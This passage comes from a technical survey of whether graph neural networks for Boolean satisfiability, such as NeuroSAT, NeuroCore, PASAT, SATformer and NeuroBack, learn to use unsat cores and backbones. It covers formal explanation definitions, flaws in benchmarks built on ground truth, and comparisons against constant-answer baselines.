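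I would use the solver check first whenever the model names a definite set of clauses, since it tests the property that makes a core an explanation and doesn't need a stored reference. For M2 it takes five calls, one for the whole set and one with each clause removed. The check needs the minimality test, or at least a size limit, because the whole formula always passes the unsatisfiability test. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark of GNN explanations, makes the same point about faithfulness, since the full input is also a faithful explanation. On small formulas, some guesses will pass too. A random subset of F's clauses is UNSAT with probability 22/128, or 17%, and a minimal core with probability only 2/128.

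A yes-or-no check gives no partial credit. {c1, c2} is only one clause short of a valid answer, but it fails just as {c7} does. Once the solver has established which answers are valid, an overlap score can measure how close a failed answer came.

Validity needs a separate test from fidelity, which measures how well an explanation's rules match the network's predictions. *LOGICXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier method that explains a network with rules about molecular fragments. The method had a reported fidelity of 66% on a dataset of mutagenic molecules, but that figure came from an abstract representation of the fragments, and none of the fragments the method finally showed to users were chemically valid.

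### What minimal cores explain about a model

The core is a reason why the formula is UNSAT. Under certain conditions, it is also a reason for the model's answer, in the formal sense defined in *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026). Let κ be the function that a classifier computes, and let v be an input described by a list of features.

- A set X of features is sufficient if κ(x) = κ(v) for every input x that has the same values as v on X. A minimal sufficient set is an abductive explanation. It answers the question "why this class?"
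- A set Y of features can flip the answer if κ(x) ≠ κ(v) for some input x that has the same values as v outside Y. A minimal set of this kind is a contrastive explanation. It answers "why not another class?"

To apply this to F, let each feature record whether one of its seven clauses is present. There are 128 possible inputs, one for each subset of the clauses, and v is the input with all seven present. Suppose the model answers correctly on all 128.

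If X is a core, every subset that contains X is UNSAT, and the model outputs "UNSAT" on all of them, so X is sufficient. If X is not a core, X alone is SAT, and the model outputs "SAT" on it, so X is not sufficient. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the cores, and the abductive explanations are the minimal cores, M1 and M2.

For contrastive explanations, only the clauses in Y may be removed. Removing all of Y gives the best chance of reaching a SAT formula, so Y can flip the answer exactly when F without Y is SAT. The minimal such sets are the seven correction sets. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that abductive and contrastive explanations have the same hitting-set duality as minimal cores and correction sets. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) uses this duality to adapt MARCO to list explanations. It also notes that a prediction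 can have many abductive explanations and that it is often unclear which to prefer.

The derivation fails if the model makes mistakes on the subsets. The earlier classifier, which answers "UNSAT" when it counts at least three unit clauses, is right about F, but its only abductive explanation on F is {c1, c3, c6}. This set is satisfiable, so a solver check would reject it. Its F1 against M1 is still 2/3, because two of its three clauses happen to be in M1. So on F, the true explanation of a classifier that only counts unit clauses scores more than twice as high as M2.

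Marques-Silva also shows how to compute abductive explanations with the core extractors used for ordinary formulas. The method translates the whole classifier into clauses, then adds a constraint that its output differs from κ(v) and, for each feature, a removable constraint that fixes that feature's value. The resulting formula is UNSAT, and its minimal cores, counting only the removable constraints, are the abductive explanations. These cores come from a formula that describes the classifier, and they match the minimal cores of F only if the classifier is right about the subsets of F.

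This method doesn't yet work for large neural networks. Marques-Silva reports no observable improvement in computing such explanations for neural networks since the first experiments in 2019, except for explanations that hold only within some distance of the input. A researcher can run the network on all 128 subsets of F's clauses, but a formula with 30 clauses has more than a billion subsets.

Running the network on a core alone does not show that the core is sufficient for the network's prediction. The network could output "UNSAT" on M2 but "SAT" when other clauses are added, in which case M2 is not sufficient. A formula with four clauses may also be very different from the formulas the network was trained on, so its output there may not show much about how it handles larger ones.

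### Why the same approach fails for SAT answers

Every subset of a satisfiable formula G is satisfiable, so a model that is always right gives the same answer on all of them. The empty set of clauses is already sufficient for that answer, and removing clauses can't change it. Marques-Silva's definitions rule out this case by requiring that the classifier predict more than one class. No set of clauses in G explains why G is SAT, because satisfiability depends on all the clauses together.

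We can fit the backbone into this framework by keeping G fixed and choosing different features, namely which of the 12 possible unit clauses are added to it. We start with none. If the model is always right, adding (a), (b), (c) or (d) alone changes its answer to "UNSAT", and no other single addition does. These four literals are the negations of the backbone literals, so the backbone corresponds to the contrastive explanations with only one feature. There are also larger contrastive explanations, such as adding (¬e) and (¬f) together, which violates c7.

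The abductive explanations then correspond to the satisfying assignments. As long as nobody adds a literal that a given assignment makes false, that assignment still satisfies the formula and the answer stays "SAT". G has three such explanations, and the backbone is what all three have in common.

### The same explanations from a different mechanism

A program that tries all 64 assignments and answers "UNSAT" if each one violates some clause is correct on F and on all its subsets. By the derivation above, its abductive explanations are exactly M1 and M2, although it never identifies a set of conflicting clauses or draws an inference from one clause to the next. A CDCL solver, which derives the conflict step by step, has the same abductive explanations.

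This follows because the definitions refer only to κ, the function from inputs to answers. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *EXPLAINER*, using a language for querying classifiers. They treat a model as a Boolean function, so two models that compute the same function get the same explanations, however they are built. Agreement of this kind is therefore evidence about a model's behaviour but does not establish its mechanism. The example is plausible, since a small transformer trained on formulas with two literals per clause appears to enumerate assignments.

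Agreement between behaviour and the core still rules out some incorrect methods. For example, a classifier that counts unit clauses fails when tested on subsets such as M1, which is UNSAT but has only two unit clauses. But the test can't distinguish between methods that are all correct. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found this problem in trained networks, where different architectures solved the same tasks perfectly by learning different rules for assigning labels.

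Some networks produce an explanation along with each answer. According to *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, these networks can be as accurate as possible even when their explanations are unrelated to how they infer the label. Most measures of faithfulness can fail to detect this.

### Pitfalls in comparing with ground truth

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, collected the ways in which a comparison with a planted explanation can be unfair. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* summarises them, and each has a counterpart in SAT:

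- The network may have a default answer. If that answer is "UNSAT", as it may be for NeuroSAT, there may be no sign of the core in its computation.
- Part of the reference may be enough. If a network only ever sees F and G, it can tell them apart by checking whether c1 is present. The explanation {c1} is then accurate, but its recall against M1 is only 1/3.
- A trivial rule may find the reference. On F, the number of clauses in which each variable occurs is 3 for a, 2 for b, c and d, and 1 for e and f. Using these counts as scores for core variables gives a ROC-AUC of 0.88 against M1. Scoring clauses by how short they are gives 0.71.
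- The network may be bad at the task. A mismatch then reveals little about the explanation method.
- The architecture may force the network to process irrelevant parts of the input. NeuroSAT averages the votes of all literals, so on F, four of the 12 votes come from e, f and their negations, which occur in no core.

The problem with trivial rules has affected real benchmarks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reports that in *GraphFramEx*'s experiments, simple baselines such as PageRank, which scores nodes by their position in the graph, almost always beat dedicated explanation methods on the early synthetic datasets. Faber and colleagues built three new benchmarks to avoid these pitfalls, and no method did well on all three.

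They also criticise tests that remove part of the input and check whether the answer changes. If either of two shapes is enough for a label, removing one doesn't change the answer, so the test wrongly scores it as unimportant. The same happens when we apply the test to F, one clause at a time, with a model that is always right. The answer changes only when we remove the necessary clause c1, so c2 to c6 get no importance.

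*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scores an explanation by whether it is enough to preserve the prediction and whether removing it changes the prediction. On three datasets with known explanations, these scores correlated strongly with F1 and accuracy, which is some evidence for such tests where a label has one main cause. But if a formula contains two minimal cores that share no clauses, removing either one leaves the formula UNSAT, so neither core can pass the removal test.

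### What evidence about the mechanism requires

To test whether a network detects a conflict, we need pairs of formulas that differ in the conflict and in as little else as possible. Take the four clauses c1, c2, c3 and c7, whose only minimal core is M1. Now exchange b in c2 with f in c7:

| | UNSAT formula | SAT control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c1 | (a) | (a) |
| c2 | (¬a ∨ b) | (¬a ∨ f) |
| c3 | (¬b) | (¬b) |
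| c7 | (e ∨ f) | (e ∨ b) |

Setting a, e and f to true and b to false satisfies the control. Both formulas have the same clause lengths and the same number of occurrences of each literal, so a classifier that uses only these numbers must give both the same answer. If a network tells many such pairs apart, including pairs of much larger formulas, it must be using how the clauses are connected.

The match can't be perfect, though. Controls have to remove the obvious shortcuts without removing every difference that a message-passing network could detect.

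Larger formulas with planted cores need another check, because the surrounding clauses may create other cores by accident. A solver can test the formula with each planted clause removed in turn. If the formula becomes SAT every time, all the planted clauses are necessary and the planted core is the only minimal one. Having only one minimal core also avoids the problem of symmetric cores, where a graph network has to give matching clauses the same scores.

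Comparing pairs of inputs tests only the network's behaviour, so the next step is to change something inside the network. In NeuroSAT, information from c1 and c3 can meet at c2 in the third round. A researcher could run the network on the UNSAT formula but replace c2's vector with the corresponding one from the control. If the network uses that vector to detect the conflict, its output should move towards "SAT", whereas replacing c7's vector should make little difference. The network might rebuild the missing information from c2's neighbours in the next round, so the replacement may have to stay in place until the end. On F itself, the experiment would have to disrupt both conflicts, because a network that also detects M2 should still output "UNSAT".

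A result like this would distinguish a network that combines c1, c2 and c3 from one that tries assignments. If the network tries assignments, the relevant internal state would be a record of which ones have failed, and changing that record should change the answer. Either claim needs a specific prediction of how a given change to the internal state will affect the network, which a probe alone doesn't provide.

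Evidence from a model's internals also needs a baseline. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes a test of methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. Most of them produced similar pictures whether the network was properly trained, had random weights or was trained on random labels. The equivalent for SAT is to run the same probe or attribution method on an untrained network. The untrained network's vectors already reflect clause lengths and how often each variable occurs, because message passing adds up messages from neighbours. Only improvement over the untrained network, and over simple rules based on these counts, can count as evidence that the model learned something.

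*GInX-Eval* (2023) adds two comparisons, which treat the reference explanation and its inverse as if they were a method's output. For a core, the inverse gives each clause outside the core a score of 1 and each clause inside it a score of 0. If the inverse scores as highly as the core on a faithfulness test, either the test doesn't work or the network doesn't depend on the core, and the score alone can't show which.

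## Can networks be trained to predict cores and backbones?

A solver can label every formula it solves, so researchers can train a network to predict cores or backbones directly. The network is given only each formula's graph. It is trained on many thousands of labeled formulas and then tested on new ones. Networks do far better than chance on some kinds of formulas, but on others their accuracy looks high only because always giving the same answer would score about as well.

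### How the labels are made

In *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, Selsam and Bjørner (2019) introduced the task with NeuroCore, a simplified NeuroSAT that gives every variable a score. All SAT competitions together had produced only about a thousand UNSAT formulas, too few for training, so they made more by splitting. Their program ran the solver Z3 on each formula for up to 60 seconds. If Z3 proved the formula UNSAT, DRAT-trim trimmed the proof, and the variables in the remaining clauses became the core variables. If Z3 ran out of time, the program chose a variable and added two easier formulas to the queue, one with the variable true and one with it false. They stopped after 150,000 labelled formulas. They point out that splitting doesn't guarantee variety. For example, if the program split F on e, both halves would still contain M1 and M2.

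Later studies reused parts of this pipeline. Li and colleagues defined a core as minimal but labelled cores with DRAT-trim, which doesn't guarantee minimality. In *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, Tönshoff and Grohe (2025) took cores from proofs by the solver CaDiCaL, but used them only as a baseline for RLAF, their method of guiding a solver. RLAF learns from how much computation the solver uses instead of from labels. Shi and colleagues labelled clauses, and Wang and colleagues labelled backbones.

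| Study | What gets a label | How | Minimal core? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selsam and Bjørner | Variables | Trimmed Z3 proofs | Not guaranteed |
| Shi and colleagues | Clauses | Every subset of the clauses | Yes, and smallest |
| Li and colleagues | Variables | DRAT-trim | Not guaranteed |
| Tönshoff and Grohe | Variables | CaDiCaL proofs | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Values of backbone variables | CadiBack | Does not apply |

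An unnecessary clause in a core harms variable labels less than clause labels. The five-clause core of H contains the unnecessary clause h5, but its variables are p, q and r with or without it. On F, though, the variable labels from a core that mixed clauses from M1 and M2 would include c and d as well as a and b.

Tönshoff and Grohe say that computing minimal cores would not have been feasible. That seems too pessimistic for their training formulas, which a solver can handle in a fraction of a second. Their graph-colouring formulas have about 3,285 clauses. Plain deletion, which tests the removal of one clause at a time, would take about five and a half minutes per formula at a tenth of a second per solver call. All 10,000 unsatisfiable formulas would take about 19 hours on their 48-core machine.

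### A crude target

NeuroCore passes messages for four rounds, compared with NeuroSAT's 26, because it has to run quickly on large formulas. It turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The training target gives each core variable equal probability and every other variable zero, so for M1 it is 1/2 each for a and b, and for M2 it would be 1/3 each for a, c and d.

A formula like F shows the effect of choosing a core arbitrarily. Suppose F appeared many times in the training data, labelled with M1 three times in five and with M2 otherwise, as deletion in a random order would do. The network then minimizes the training objective by outputting the average of the targets, which is 0.43 for a, 0.30 for b, and 0.13 each for c and d. This average summarizes reasonably well which variables matter, but it doesn't describe either conflict.

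Selsam and Bjørner themselves call it "simplistic" to predict only whether a variable is in the core. For some formulas even the smallest core includes every variable, so the label contains no information. Even when the core is small, perhaps only a few of its variables are good for a solver to guess. They suggest that a better target would score each variable by its importance in the whole proof.

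The first problem is common in random formulas. Tönshoff and Grohe found that in almost all of their UNSAT 3-SAT training formulas, which have 200 variables and 853 clauses, the extracted core contained every variable. They dropped the target for 3-SAT because it was effectively constant.

### Does the network beat a constant answer?

Li and colleagues trained four types of network, including a GCN (a standard and fairly simple GNN), to predict core variables on seven kinds of formulas. They tested three of the types on both kinds of graph and NeuroSAT on one. All seven combinations of network and graph scored 99.65% on medium 3-SAT formulas, which have 40 to 200 variables.

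Such different networks may agree to two decimal places because they all give the same constant answer. In these formulas each variable occurs about 12.8 times on average, and each occurrence is negated with probability one half, so the chance that all of a variable's occurrences have the same sign is roughly 2 × e⁻⁶·⁴, or 0.33%. Setting such a variable to that sign satisfies all its clauses, so no refutation can use them, and the variable can't be in the core. A predictor that always answers "in the core" could therefore score at most about 99.67%, and would come close if the core contains nearly every other variable, as Tönshoff and Grohe's result suggests. (Their "all the variables" can't be quite literal, since by the same calculation many formulas with 200 variables have at least one that can't be in the core.) The 99.65% score is therefore not evidence that any of the networks learned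 to find a core.

For three other kinds of formulas, the constant answer is easier to check. *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs* gives average core sizes for datasets generated by the same recipe:

- SR formulas come from NeuroSAT's generator, which adds random clauses until the formula becomes UNSAT.
- CA formulas have communities, groups of variables that mostly share clauses with each other.
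- PS formulas have a few variables that occur very often and many that occur rarely.

The next table compares the accuracies with that of always giving the better constant answer, which is "in the core" for SR and PS and "not in the core" for CA. The shares only approximate those in the benchmark, because they come from different formulas.

| Dataset | Variables in the core | Constant answer | NeuroSAT | GCN |
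| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SR, easy | 79% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| SR, medium | 83% | 82.8% | 90.1% | 88.1% |
| CA, easy | 19% | 81.1% | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| CA, medium | 14% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| PS, easy | 69% | 69.2% | 86.2% | 85.3% |
| PS, medium | 53% | 53.3% | 88.5% | 87.7% |

On SR formulas, NeuroSAT beats the constant answer by 12 percentage points on the easy set and 7 on the medium one, so it learned something about SR cores. On CA formulas, its lead is less than 3 points on the easy set and disappears on the medium one. Its clearest success is on medium PS formulas, where it makes about a quarter as many errors as the constant answer. It could do this without detecting conflicts, because the number of clauses per variable varies widely in PS formulas, and a variable that occurs often is probably more likely to be in the core.

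The other three kinds of formulas encode graph problems, such as finding a clique, a set of nodes that are all joined to each other. Accuracies on these range from 94% to almost 100%, and the seven combinations differ by less than 0.1 percentage points on each dataset. The combinations may all give a constant answer or may all have learned the same simple rule, but we can't tell which from the accuracies alone.

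### Better rankings

The hypergraph model, PASAT, differs from NeuroCore in two main ways. First, clauses that share a literal exchange messages directly. Second, PASAT keeps two vectors for each variable, a shared one and another that it adds to the shared one for the plain literal and subtracts from it for the negated literal. It computes the core score from the shared vector only, which makes sense because negating every literal in a formula doesn't change which variables are in its cores. In F, for example, c1, c2 and c3 would become (¬a), (a ∨ ¬b) and (b), which still conflict. Training also includes the negated version of each formula and penalizes PASAT if its scores for the two versions differ.

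The comparison with NeuroCore uses PR-AUC, ROC-AUC and precision at k, where k is the size of the core. Random scores would give a precision and a PR-AUC close to the share of variables in the core, and a ROC-AUC of 0.5. Each cell lists NeuroCore's result first, then PASAT's.

| Dataset | Variables in the core | Precision | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SR, easy | 79% | 0.865 / 0.896 | 0.917 / 0.950 | 0.769 / 0.839 |
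| SR, medium | 83% | 0.874 / 0.900 | 0.922 / 0.953 | 0.789 / 0.863 |
| SR, hard | 93% | 0.945 / 0.956 | 0.974 / 0.985 | 0.856 / 0.913 |
| CA, easy | 19% | 0.335 / 0.424 | 0.443 / 0.553 | 0.672 / 0.759 |
| CA, medium | 14% | 0.191 / 0.307 | 0.272 / 0.406 | 0.573 / 0.666 |
| CA, hard | 14% | 0.189 / 0.493 | 0.285 / 0.575 | 0.571 / 0.784 |
| PS, easy | 69% | 0.852 / 0.864 | 0.920 / 0.930 | 0.826 / 0.845 |
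| PS, medium | 53% | 0.749 / 0.775 | 0.809 / 0.838 | 0.826 / 0.861 |
| PS, hard | 51% | 0.721 / 0.752 | 0.766 / 0.803 | 0.835 / 0.880 |

The highest precision in the table, 0.956 on hard SR formulas, is only slightly above the 0.93 that random scores would get. PASAT's precision on hard CA formulas is lower, at 0.493, but is about three and a half times the random level. PASAT ranks core variables better than NeuroCore on all nine datasets, by all three measures. A GCN had a ROC-AUC of 0.505 on medium CA formulas, which is practically random and consistent with it doing no better there than always giving the same answer.

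On CA formulas, the hypergraph and the direct messages between clauses raised the average precision from 0.238 to 0.360, and the other changes added another 0.048. This may be because CA cores are local. A hard CA formula has about 300 variables in 3 to 10 communities, and its core has 42 variables on average, so many cores could lie mostly within one community. A network could then rank variables well by finding the most tightly constrained community, without working out how its clauses conflict.

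PASAT's developers chose some of its settings from a range but ran the baselines with their default settings. This may account for a small part of PASAT's lead. They also tested it on formulas from the SAT competitions, where its ROC-AUC was 0.803 for 2023 and 0.853 for 2024, against 0.779 and 0.784 for NeuroCore, so networks can rank core variables in more than synthetic formulas.

### Predicting clauses

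A core is a set of clauses, so SATformer's clause scores are closer to an explanation than scores for variables. Shi and colleagues trained it to classify formulas as SAT or UNSAT and to score their clauses at the same time. As in NeuroCore, the scores always add up to 1. Every clause in a satisfiable formula is labeled 0, and the formula adds nothing to the training objective for clauses. SATformer therefore never learns to indicate that a formula has no core, and it would still divide a total score of 1 among the clauses of G.

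To find out whether the core labels helped with the SAT-or-UNSAT answer, they trained a second version without them. The test sets each had 50 SAT and 50 UNSAT formulas:

| Variables per formula | With core labels | Without core labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 10 | 94% | 89% |
| 20 | 77% | 67% |
| 40 | 68% | 57% |
| 60 | 61% | 51% |

In total, that is 300 right answers out of 400 instead of 264. The choice of test formulas can't explain a difference this large, although another training run might give a different result. Learning about cores seems to help the network answer, but this could be because the second task gives it a better general representation of the formula. The result therefore doesn't establish that SATformer finds a core and then answers "UNSAT" because of it.

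They also examined SATformer's attention weights, which determine how much information passes between each pair of clauses. They split the clauses into two halves, one with high core scores and one with low. Pairs within the high-scoring half received 68% of the attention, compared with 25% if it were spread evenly. However, SATformer predicted these scores itself, so the result shows that its attention goes to the clauses it scores highly, which may or may not be the ones that conflict.

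### Predicting backbones

Wang and colleagues built NeuroBack, a network that predicts the values of backbone variables. They collected 60,143 satisfiable formulas and made a second version of each by negating every backbone variable, which reverses all the labels, so the dataset has 120,286 formulas. They used only formulas for which CadiBack finished within a time limit and found at least one backbone variable.

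The average backbone share of 27% mentioned earlier comes from the paper's text. Its table gives 35% for the large set used for initial training and 23% for the smaller set of competition formulas used afterwards. The share ranges from 8% for random competition formulas to 53% for formulas from model-counting competitions, so an average is a poor guide to the share for any one kind of formula.

NeuroBack predicts a value for every variable in a new formula, but it doesn't predict which variables are in the backbone. For G, its training labels would be "false" for a, b, c and d, with no label for e and f. Even if all its predictions for G were right, a reader couldn't tell from them that a is forced to be false and e is free.

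After the second stage of training, the network predicted backbone values on held-out competition formulas with 88.7% accuracy, 94.1% precision and 91.4% recall. If these figures come from the same set of variables, about 79% of the labels must have had the same value. The figures from after the first stage also imply 79%. The mirror images should make the two values equally common, so that a constant answer would score 50%. With 79% of the labels the same, a constant answer could score 79%, which is more than the network's 75.1% accuracy after the first stage and about ten points less than its final accuracy.

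The training and test data may also overlap. Wang and colleagues held out a random tenth of the competition set, which included mirror images of the formulas. Unless they kept each pair together, most held-out formulas had their mirror image in the training data.

For the final test, NeuroBack used its predictions as the first values that the solver Kissat tries for each variable. NeuroBack could process 308 of the 400 formulas from the 2022 SAT competition within its memory limit. Kissat solved 193 of these by itself and 203 with the predictions, an increase of 5.2%. Accurate predictions don't always help, though. NeuroBack cites an earlier model by Wu that predicted 78% of backbone values correctly but didn't make the solver MiniSat any faster.

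### Why a useful prediction need not be an explanation

NeuroCore is also meant to speed up solvers. A CDCL solver keeps an activity score for each variable, which is high if the variable was involved in recent conflicts, and next guesses a value for the variable with the highest score. NeuroCore periodically replaces these scores, once every 100 seconds in MiniSat. With this change, MiniSat solved 10% more formulas from the 2018 competition, Glucose 11% more and Z3 6% more. On a set of hard scheduling problems, whose easier subproblems were part of the training data, Glucose solved 20% more.

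Tönshoff and Grohe report that in later experiments by Selsam and Bjørner, NeuroCore's improvement was barely distinguishable from that of an untrained network with random weights, so these gains are weak evidence that it recognises conflicts. New conflicts outweigh the scores NeuroCore supplies within a fraction of a second, so much of the benefit may come from occasionally redirecting the solver's search.

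PASAT's solver results raise a similar doubt. With its scores, Glucose and CaDiCaL solved 40 more formulas in total across three competitions, and 21 of those were satisfiable. A satisfiable formula has no core, so the scores can't have helped on those 21 by identifying one. They may have picked out tightly constrained variables, which are good to guess early whether or not the formula has a solution.

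Solvers can also do better with scores that aren't trained to predict the core. RLAF trains a network to give each variable a weight, and rewards it when the solver makes fewer guesses. On graph-colouring and cryptographic formulas, this sped up both Glucose and another solver, March, more than core predictions did. The variables with high weights were mostly core variables, so core membership is related to what helps a solver, but it isn't the same thing. How much a solver should rely on core predictions also varies with the type of formula. When Tönshoff and Grohe tuned the influence of these predictions, the best setting for Glucose changed a variable's weight by at most 1% on cryptographic formulas, but could multiply it by up to 1,001 on colouring formulas.

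A smaller core can slow a solver down. Shi and colleagues examined four UNSAT formulas on which SATformer led CaDiCaL to a slightly smaller core. CaDiCaL learned fewer clauses on two of them, but 15% and 19% more on the other two. The researchers conclude that the network should direct the solver to the core that is easiest to prove unsatisfiable, which may not be the smallest.

Explanations have to meet a stricter standard, because a few errors can ruin them. PASAT's precision of 0.956 on hard SR formulas means that if we take as many top-ranked variables as the core has, we miss about 12 of the 278 core variables on average. This hardly matters for a solver that only needs good variables to guess, but leaving out a single variable of a minimal core removes at least two of its clauses, and the remaining clauses are satisfiable. In F, a ranking that puts a and c first gets one of M1's two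 variables right, but the only clauses that contain no other variables are c1 and c4, which don't conflict.

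## Do networks trained only on the answer use cores and backbones?

NeuroSAT is trained only on a one-bit label for each formula, "SAT" or "UNSAT". If it learns to represent cores or backbones, it does so because they help it predict that label. Whether they help seems to depend on the training formulas. On its standard data, NeuroSAT learns to search for a satisfying assignment, and "UNSAT" means roughly that it hasn't found one. On formulas with small planted cores, the same architecture learns to detect the cores. The evidence about backbones is weaker than it first appears.

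### What the training formulas reward

Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on pairs of SR formulas with 10 to 40 variables. Their program adds random clauses until the formula becomes UNSAT, then creates a satisfiable twin by negating one literal in the last clause. With 40 variables, a formula has almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literal occurrences. The twins differ in only one negation, so simple counts are almost useless for telling them apart.

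The twins differ in how their last clause relates to the backbone of the earlier clauses. In the unsatisfiable twin, the earlier clauses are satisfiable together, but every assignment that satisfies them makes all of the last clause's literals false. The negations of those literals are therefore in the backbone of the earlier clauses. The satisfiable twin's last clause contains one of these backbone literals, so every solution of the earlier clauses also satisfies it. F has this structure if we put c1 last. G forces ¬a, so adding (a) makes it UNSAT, while adding (¬a) leaves its solutions unchanged.

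A network that could compute backbones would do well on such pairs, but so would one that only finds satisfying assignments, because only one formula in each pair is satisfiable.

### NeuroSAT looks for an assignment

NeuroSAT correctly classifies 85% of new formulas with 40 variables, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. Selsam and colleagues followed the literals' votes from round to round to see how it does this. At first, almost every literal votes UNSAT with low confidence. When NeuroSAT answers "SAT", a few scattered literals change their votes first, and soon afterwards every literal votes SAT with high confidence and the votes stop changing. Otherwise, the votes stay weakly UNSAT for as long as the network runs.

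At the switch, the literals' vectors separate into two clusters. One cluster usually contains the literals that are true in some satisfying assignment, and the other contains their negations. The vectors don't show which cluster is which, so Selsam and colleagues tried both and found a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, nearly all of the 73% that NeuroSAT classified correctly.

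A "SAT" answer usually means that NeuroSAT has found a solution, while "UNSAT" is its default. On a test set with equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, about 95% of its SAT answers are right, but only 78% of its UNSAT answers are. More rounds can change the answer. NeuroSAT solves fewer than 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in the 26 rounds used in training, and 25% in about four times as many. It presumably answered "UNSAT" for the additional 15% or so until it found a solution.

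The search also works on formulas quite unlike the training data. Selsam and colleagues ran NeuroSAT for 512 rounds on 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encode graph problems such as colouring, and extracted solutions for 85% of them. This would be hard to explain if NeuroSAT had only learned statistical quirks of SR formulas.

If NeuroSAT outputs "UNSAT" on F, then M1 = {c1, c2, c3} shows that the output is correct, but M1 is probably not the reason for that output.

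### With planted cores, it detects them

In a second experiment, Selsam and colleagues trained the same architecture on different data. Each UNSAT formula contained one of three small cores, with three to nine clauses. Two were pigeonhole formulas, and the third came from a textbook by Knuth. To build each pair of satisfiable and UNSAT formulas, their program negated one literal in a core to make it satisfiable, then added random clauses until the formula became UNSAT. It then negated a literal in the last added clause to get the satisfiable formula, and restored the original core to get the UNSAT one.

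The resulting network, NeuroUNSAT, classified every test formula correctly. It voted UNSAT with high confidence when the core was present, which NeuroSAT never does. In 98% of cases, the literals of the core formed their own cluster. For this network, the core does seem to be the reason for the answer.

But the test formulas contained the same three cores as the training formulas, so NeuroUNSAT may only have learned to recognise those three. Selsam and colleagues don't expect the network to work on other cores, and see no evidence that it learned a general way to prove formulas UNSAT.

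The smallest of the three patterns encodes the claim that two pigeons fit into one hole, using the clauses (p), (q) and (¬p ∨ ¬q). Substituting a for p and ¬b for q gives c1, c3 and c2, so M1 was one of NeuroUNSAT's training patterns. It was also easy to locate, because the random clauses have at least two literals and a unit clause could only come from this pattern or its satisfiable version.

M2 = {c1, c4, c5, c6} was not among the patterns, although it requires only one more step of unit propagation. Deleting c2 from F leaves M2 as the only minimal core. A network that applies unit propagation should still answer "UNSAT", but one that had memorised three patterns would have no basis for that answer. A better test would place longer chains of the same kind among random clauses, so that the formulas resemble the training data.

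NeuroUNSAT must have learned more than unit propagation, though. The pigeonhole formula with three pigeons and two holes has three clauses that each require one pigeon to have a hole and six that each stop two pigeons from sharing a hole. None of the nine is a unit clause, so unit propagation can't start. NeuroUNSAT must either try out values or recognise the pattern as a whole, and with only three patterns to learn, recognition seems more likely.

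Selsam and colleagues also mention an experiment, left out for lack of space, in which they trained the architecture to predict, for each literal, whether some satisfying assignment makes it true. In a satisfiable formula, the answer is no exactly when the literal's negation is in the backbone, so this amounts to predicting the backbone. They report high accuracy without giving a figure. This network made reasonable predictions within a few rounds and showed no sudden switch. However, its training labels covered individual literals, so the experiment doesn't show that a network trained on a single bit would learn to predict the backbone.

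### What NeuroSAT's vectors contain

Shoham and colleagues ran the standard NeuroSAT for 500 rounds on thousands of satisfiable formulas with 500 to 2,000 variables. They then computed the principal components of its 128-number literal vectors, which are the directions in which the vectors vary most. The first component accounts for about 90% of the variation and the second for about 8%, so two numbers per literal capture nearly all of it.

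The sign of the first number gives the literal's current truth value. A literal and its negation have opposite signs for all but 2% to 7% of variables, depending on the type of formula. After the first round, the assignment is exactly the majority vote, which makes a variable true if it appears at least as often without negation as with it.

The size of the first number reflects the variable's support, the number of clauses that it alone satisfies. Variables with no support are near zero, and those with more support are further away. Shoham and colleagues chose a range of values for each level of support and counted how often the literals fell within it. These are their results for random formulas near the threshold:

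| Outcome of the run | Support 0 | Support 1 | Support 2 | Support 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved | 81% | 76% | 84% | 92% |
| Failed | 60% | 60% | 70% | 76% |
| Failed, far from any solution | 46% | 43% | 54% | 61% |

The ranges overlap for the higher levels, so NeuroSAT distinguishes low support from high support but not, say, two from three. (An appendix swaps the figures of 60% and 46% for support 0, so the order of those two is uncertain.) The encoding is worse in failed runs, but this doesn't establish that a bad encoding causes failure, because a run that is stuck for some other reason might also encode support badly.

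Support matters for search because changing a variable with no support doesn't violate any clause. After about 30 rounds, NeuroSAT changes only literals whose first number is between −2 and 2, a range Shoham and colleagues call the zero-support zone. It changes fewer than two variables per round on average. This resembles WalkSAT, a local search method that repeatedly picks a violated clause and flips one of its variables.

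Shoham and colleagues then built this preference into WalkSAT. Their version flips a variable with support 0 two-thirds of the time and one with support 1 otherwise, and it reached a solution about 1.5 times faster than standard WalkSAT. NeuroSAT still needed fewer steps than either, so the modified algorithm leaves something out. They say they can't explain which principles guide the first 30 rounds, when NeuroSAT changes dozens of variables at a time.

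They also trained a much smaller network to reproduce NeuroSAT's vectors. The main text says it solves as many formulas as NeuroSAT, but the appendix gives lower figures for random formulas near the threshold, such as 16% compared with NeuroSAT's 43% at 4.25 clauses per variable.

### Does it also know the backbone?

Shoham and colleagues go on to argue that NeuroSAT identifies backbone variables, based on two experiments.

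In the first, they chose an assignment for 1,000 variables and generated 15,000 random clauses that it satisfies. Such a dense formula has very few solutions, and nearly all its variables are in the backbone. They picked three backbone variables and added one clause that contradicts all three, which makes the formula UNSAT. NeuroSAT's training pairs are built the same way, but with far fewer variables and clauses. In the network's vectors, the three variables moved into the zero-support zone, away from almost all the others, as did literals in the clauses that these three variables support. When the three variables were not in the backbone, the formula stayed satisfiable and nothing similar happened.

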